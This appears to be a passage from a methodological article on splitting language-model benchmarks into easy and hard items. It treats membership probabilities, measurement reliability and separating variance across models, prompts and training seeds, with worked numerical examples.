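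These percentages describe what the researcher knows about p, and they move towards 0 or 100% as answers accumulate, unless p lies exactly at the threshold. With unlimited answers from one fixed model, membership would become a fixed label, so for a single model the choice between a label and a probability depends partly on how many answers the researcher can collect.

Under the uniform prior, 10% of the items have p at or below 0.1, which may be far from true. Chakma and colleagues measured pass rates at or below 0.1 on 292 of their 1,023 problems, or 29%. A simple correction keeps the prior flat on each side of the threshold and changes only the share below it. Raising that share from 10% to 29% multiplies the odds that an item is hard by about 3.6. The table also shows a dataset with few hard items, like GSM8K for a strong model.

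| Share of items that are truly hard | No success in 8 | One success in 8 | No success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (uniform prior) | 61% | 23% | 97% |
| 29% | 85% | 51% | 99% |
| 2% | 23% | 5% | 85% |

In the 2% dataset, most items with eight failures out of eight are not truly hard. In the 29% dataset, an item with one success in eight is slightly more likely to be hard than easy, yet the usual rule labels it easy.

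The shape of the prior on each side of the threshold also matters. If most hard items have p very close to 0, they almost never produce a correct answer, so the figure for no success rises and the figure for one success falls. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz estimate that Chakma and colleagues used to predict agreement could serve as the prior. It would have to come from the same reference model and settings, and with only a few answers per item it would be imprecise near the threshold.

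Researchers can avoid much of the conflict by publishing k and N for every item. These counts are as fixed and checkable as a label, and anyone can use them to recover the original hard set, apply another threshold or calculate a probability.

### Four ways to use uncertain membership

With 1,000 items, eight answers each and the 29% prior, about 228 items will have no successes, 140 will have one, 100 will have two and the rest will have more. The usual rule puts the 228 items with no successes in the hard set. About 194 of them are truly hard, and the rule misses another 91 truly hard items. If a new model scores 80% on truly easy items and 40% on truly hard ones, regardless of how many successes each item had, a researcher would measure the results in the table.

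| Method | Hard items | Easy items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True sides | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Fixed labels | 46% | 75% | 29 points |
| Drop items with one or two successes | 46% | 80% | 34 points |
| Weight items by membership probability | 51% | 75% | 24 points |

Dropping the middle band is easy to explain and carry out, but here it discards 240 items and cleans only the easy side. Of the items with no success, 15% are still truly easy. More answers would help, and the researcher could collect them only where needed. Eight more for each of the 228 items with no success would be 1,824 answers in total. About 148 items would still have no success, and 95% of those would be truly hard. Under a uniform prior, an item needs 15 straight failures to reach an 80% probability of being truly hard, and 28 to reach 95%. The items that remain are harder than typical hard items, and the gap between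 the easy and hard groups is larger than in the original question.

Weighting keeps every item and needs no extra answers. An item with an 85% chance of being hard counts as 0.85 of a hard item and 0.15 of an easy one. But the measured gap falls to 24 points, smaller than with fixed labels, because items with one success now make up a quarter of the hard group's weight, and about half of those items are easy.

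It is better to plot the new model's accuracy against the membership probabilities. In the example, accuracy is 60% where the probability is 51% and 46% where it is 85%, and a straight line through these points reaches the true value, 40%, at a probability of 100%. This method requires trusting the prior and assuming that items near the boundary are typical of their side. If accuracy changes gradually with difficulty, the relationship is curved, and extending a straight line can overcorrect.

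The third method is to draw many new sets of labels from the probabilities and report the spread of the results. In the example, the hard-set accuracy would average about 51%, as with weighting, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. That spread does not reflect the 11-point error in the average. Redrawing labels takes almost no compute when scoring existing answers, but easy-to-hard training would need new runs for each redraw.

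Treating difficulty as continuous removes the threshold, so no item can switch between easy and hard. The researcher instead fits a curve for accuracy against estimated difficulty. This requires an assumption about the curve's shape, and errors in the difficulty estimates still flatten the curve. The amount of flattening depends on the estimates' reliability, which is the share of the variation between items that would reappear in a new measurement. If reliability is 0.65, a fitted straight line has about 65% of the true slope.

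That value is realistic. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested language models with several combinations of instruction wording and option order. For every model, item difficulty measured under a single combination had a reliability of at most 0.65. Averaging over four combinations would raise a reliability of 0.65 to 0.88.

Correcting for low reliability afterwards is risky. The textbook method divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, and it fails when the reliability estimates are close to zero. Li and Ni applied it to two difficulty scores for CIFAR-100 images, each averaged over two training seeds, and got impossible correlations (above 1 or below -1) in 70 of 100 classes. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the formula, which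 makes the correction smaller. In a simulation with 500 items, this more than halved the error.

### Difficulties with uncertainties in Easy2Hard-Bench

*Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives each item a continuous difficulty with an uncertainty. It has six datasets, including E2H-AMC, which Bao and colleagues used in their experiments on rewording. Each dataset has its own difficulty scale from 0 to 1.

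The team calculated them in two ways. For the mathematics competitions and for three datasets with answers from language models (GSM8K, ARC and Winogrande), they used the Rasch formula with an added chance c of guessing correctly:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

With four options and c = 0.25, a solver whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. The team fitted the formula with Bayesian methods, which give a distribution for each β, and its width measures the uncertainty in β. For programming problems and chess puzzles, they used the Glicko-2 rating system, treating each attempt as a game between a person and a problem. A problem's rating deviation shrinks with more attempts.

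The uncertainty in a difficulty estimate is sometimes large. One chess puzzle has a difficulty of 0.418 ± 0.194 and ranks at the 89th percentile, and another has 0.299 ± 0.031 and ranks at the 71st. If the ± values are standard deviations and the errors are normal, there is a 27% chance that the second puzzle is harder. Labelling the hardest 30% of puzzles as hard would give both the same label, although the first has about a one in four chance of belonging below the cut. The published value for one programming problem is 0.062 ± 0.122. The normal approximation fails for this problem because it would put much of the probability below zero.

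The ± values also leave out some important sources of error. For the competitions, the team had only the percentage of students who solved each problem, and they assumed that students at a given contest level were equally able every year. If one year's students were stronger, all of that year's problems would look easier than they were, and the ± values would not include this error.

For the three datasets rated by language models, Ding and colleagues searched for the subset of available models whose ranking of the items came closest to human rankings, so the uncertainty applies only to that subset. They then reported that the difficulties agreed well with human judgement, especially on GSM8K. If they used the same human rankings to select the models, some of this agreement resulted from the selection.

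The subset may also have been small. A poster by Ding and colleagues shows items from these datasets with uncertainties of up to 0.164. A thousand models with a 50% success rate on an item would fix its Rasch difficulty to within about 0.06 units. Because the Rasch scale covers several units, that is probably a much smaller fraction of its scale than 0.164 is of the scale on the poster.

For their easy-to-hard experiment, Ding and colleagues sorted the training items into seven bins by estimated difficulty, trained a model on each bin and interpolated between the results. Training helped most on test items of similar difficulty. The bins were fixed, so the uncertainty in the difficulty estimates was not used to choose each model's training items. They also subtracted the result of one model trained on random items from all seven results, so chance variation in that run would affect the whole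 comparison.

Kordi and colleagues also fitted distributions for their Rasch difficulties but sorted items into bins using only the averages. Both teams therefore had the information needed to redraw their splits but didn't use it for training.

### A probability still needs a reference model

The main objection to membership probabilities is that they depend on the reference model, prompt and temperature as much as labels do. A 97% chance that an item is hard applies only to one model under one set of conditions. The same item may be easy for another model, and the 97% does not account for that possibility.

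When membership is averaged over models, the resulting probability can reflect differences between models rather than uncertainty from having too few answers. Suppose model A solves an item 5% of the time and model B solves it 60% of the time. With a threshold of τ = 0.1, the item is certainly hard for A and certainly easy for B, and a researcher might report a 50% probability that it is hard. That 50% is the share of models for which the item is hard, so sampling more answers won't change it.

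Such a share is meaningful only for a stated population of models, because the item's probability can differ between populations. One researcher might choose all models on a leaderboard, which can include many variants of one popular model, and another might choose models of a certain size. Ding and colleagues in effect chose models that rank questions as people do.

Li and Ni recommend that researchers average over a condition if its values are interchangeable and the reported result doesn't name it. If the result names the condition, as in "two-shot accuracy", they should report a separate result for each value. When in doubt, Li and Ni recommend separate results, because averaging can conceal a reversal. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points below Llama-3.2-3B without examples in the prompt and 16.6 points above it with two examples. The average puts Qwen2-1.5B 6.4 points ahead.

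Under this rule, a split for "questions that are hard for GPT-4o-mini" should average over sampled answers and equivalent wordings. Its name should include the model, temperature and length limit, since changing any of these changes the measurement rather than repeating it. Training runs with different seeds count as repetitions if the claim is about a way of training models, but not if it is about a released model, which has only one set of weights.

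### A model with separate sources of variation

A single statistical model can keep these sources apart. Let the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), be a sum of terms:

log-odds = average + item + model + prompt + seed + item×model + item×prompt + item×seed.

The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution with that p, which adds the sampling noise. The model, prompt and seed terms make every item easier or harder by the same amount. They change the hard set under a fixed threshold, but not under a rule that takes the hardest 30%. The terms marked × change the order of the items, so they affect the hard set under both rules.

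In an invented example, the variance is 4 between items, 1.5 for item×model, 0.5 for item×prompt and 0.3 for item×seed. Using 32 answers adds a sampling variance of about 0.35 when p is near 0.1. The table gives the reliability of the items' relative difficulty for two claims.

| Measurement | Hard for this population of models | Hard for this one trained model |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt, 32 answers | 0.60 | 0.87 |
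| One model, one prompt, 320 answers | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| One model, ten prompts, 32 answers each | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Five models, each with its own prompt, 64 answers each | 0.89 | not measured |

The last three rows use the same number of answers. The best way to allocate them depends on the claim, because differences between models are noise in the first column but part of what the researcher wants to measure in the second.

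Several teams have fitted parts of such a model. Messing comes closest, with terms for items, prompts, temperature, models, most pairings of these four, and repeated answers. Messing treats prompts as a random sample from a larger set but models and temperatures as fixed, because researchers usually choose a model deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of models.

On MMLU, Messing attributed 80% of the variance in the estimated average score to differences between items, 10.5% to interactions between items and models, 6.7% to differences between models and 2.7% to prompts. These shares don't carry over directly to splits, because variation between items adds error to an average score but is what a split is meant to capture. They also understate how much noise in individual answers affects a single label, since averaging reduces that noise.

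How much each source contributes to the variance differs greatly between tasks. When Messing had three models judge whether responses were safe, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% on average, but the interaction between prompt and judge accounted for 12.4%, so rewording the prompt affected the judges differently.

Keller and colleagues fitted a related statistical model to results from 22 language models, with one term for variation between questions and another for inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83% on each. One task asks about simple tables, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The table questions differed more from one another, and the models answered each of them more consistently. A hard set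 from the table task should therefore be more stable than one from the logic task, despite the similar average scores.

Other studies separate some of the same sources of variance for tasks without right answers. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that repeated sampling from one model accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance in its outputs. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculated reliability for any number of models and prompts, including the uncertainty in the variance terms.

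*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures how much answers to each survey question vary across 10 sampling seeds, 30 prompt variants and several models. It calculates these three kinds of variation separately, so its estimate of the variation between models still includes some noise from the limited number of answers. Estimating all three jointly would subtract that noise.

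None of these studies varies training seeds together with sampling, prompts and models. Li and Ni examine both seeds and prompts, but in separate experiments. A pilot could estimate all the terms without measuring a whole dataset. With four kinds of model, five training seeds for each, four prompts, 200 items and eight answers per combination, it would require 128,000 answers, fewer than Chakma and colleagues generated to test two of their predictions. Training the 20 models would cost more than generating the answers.
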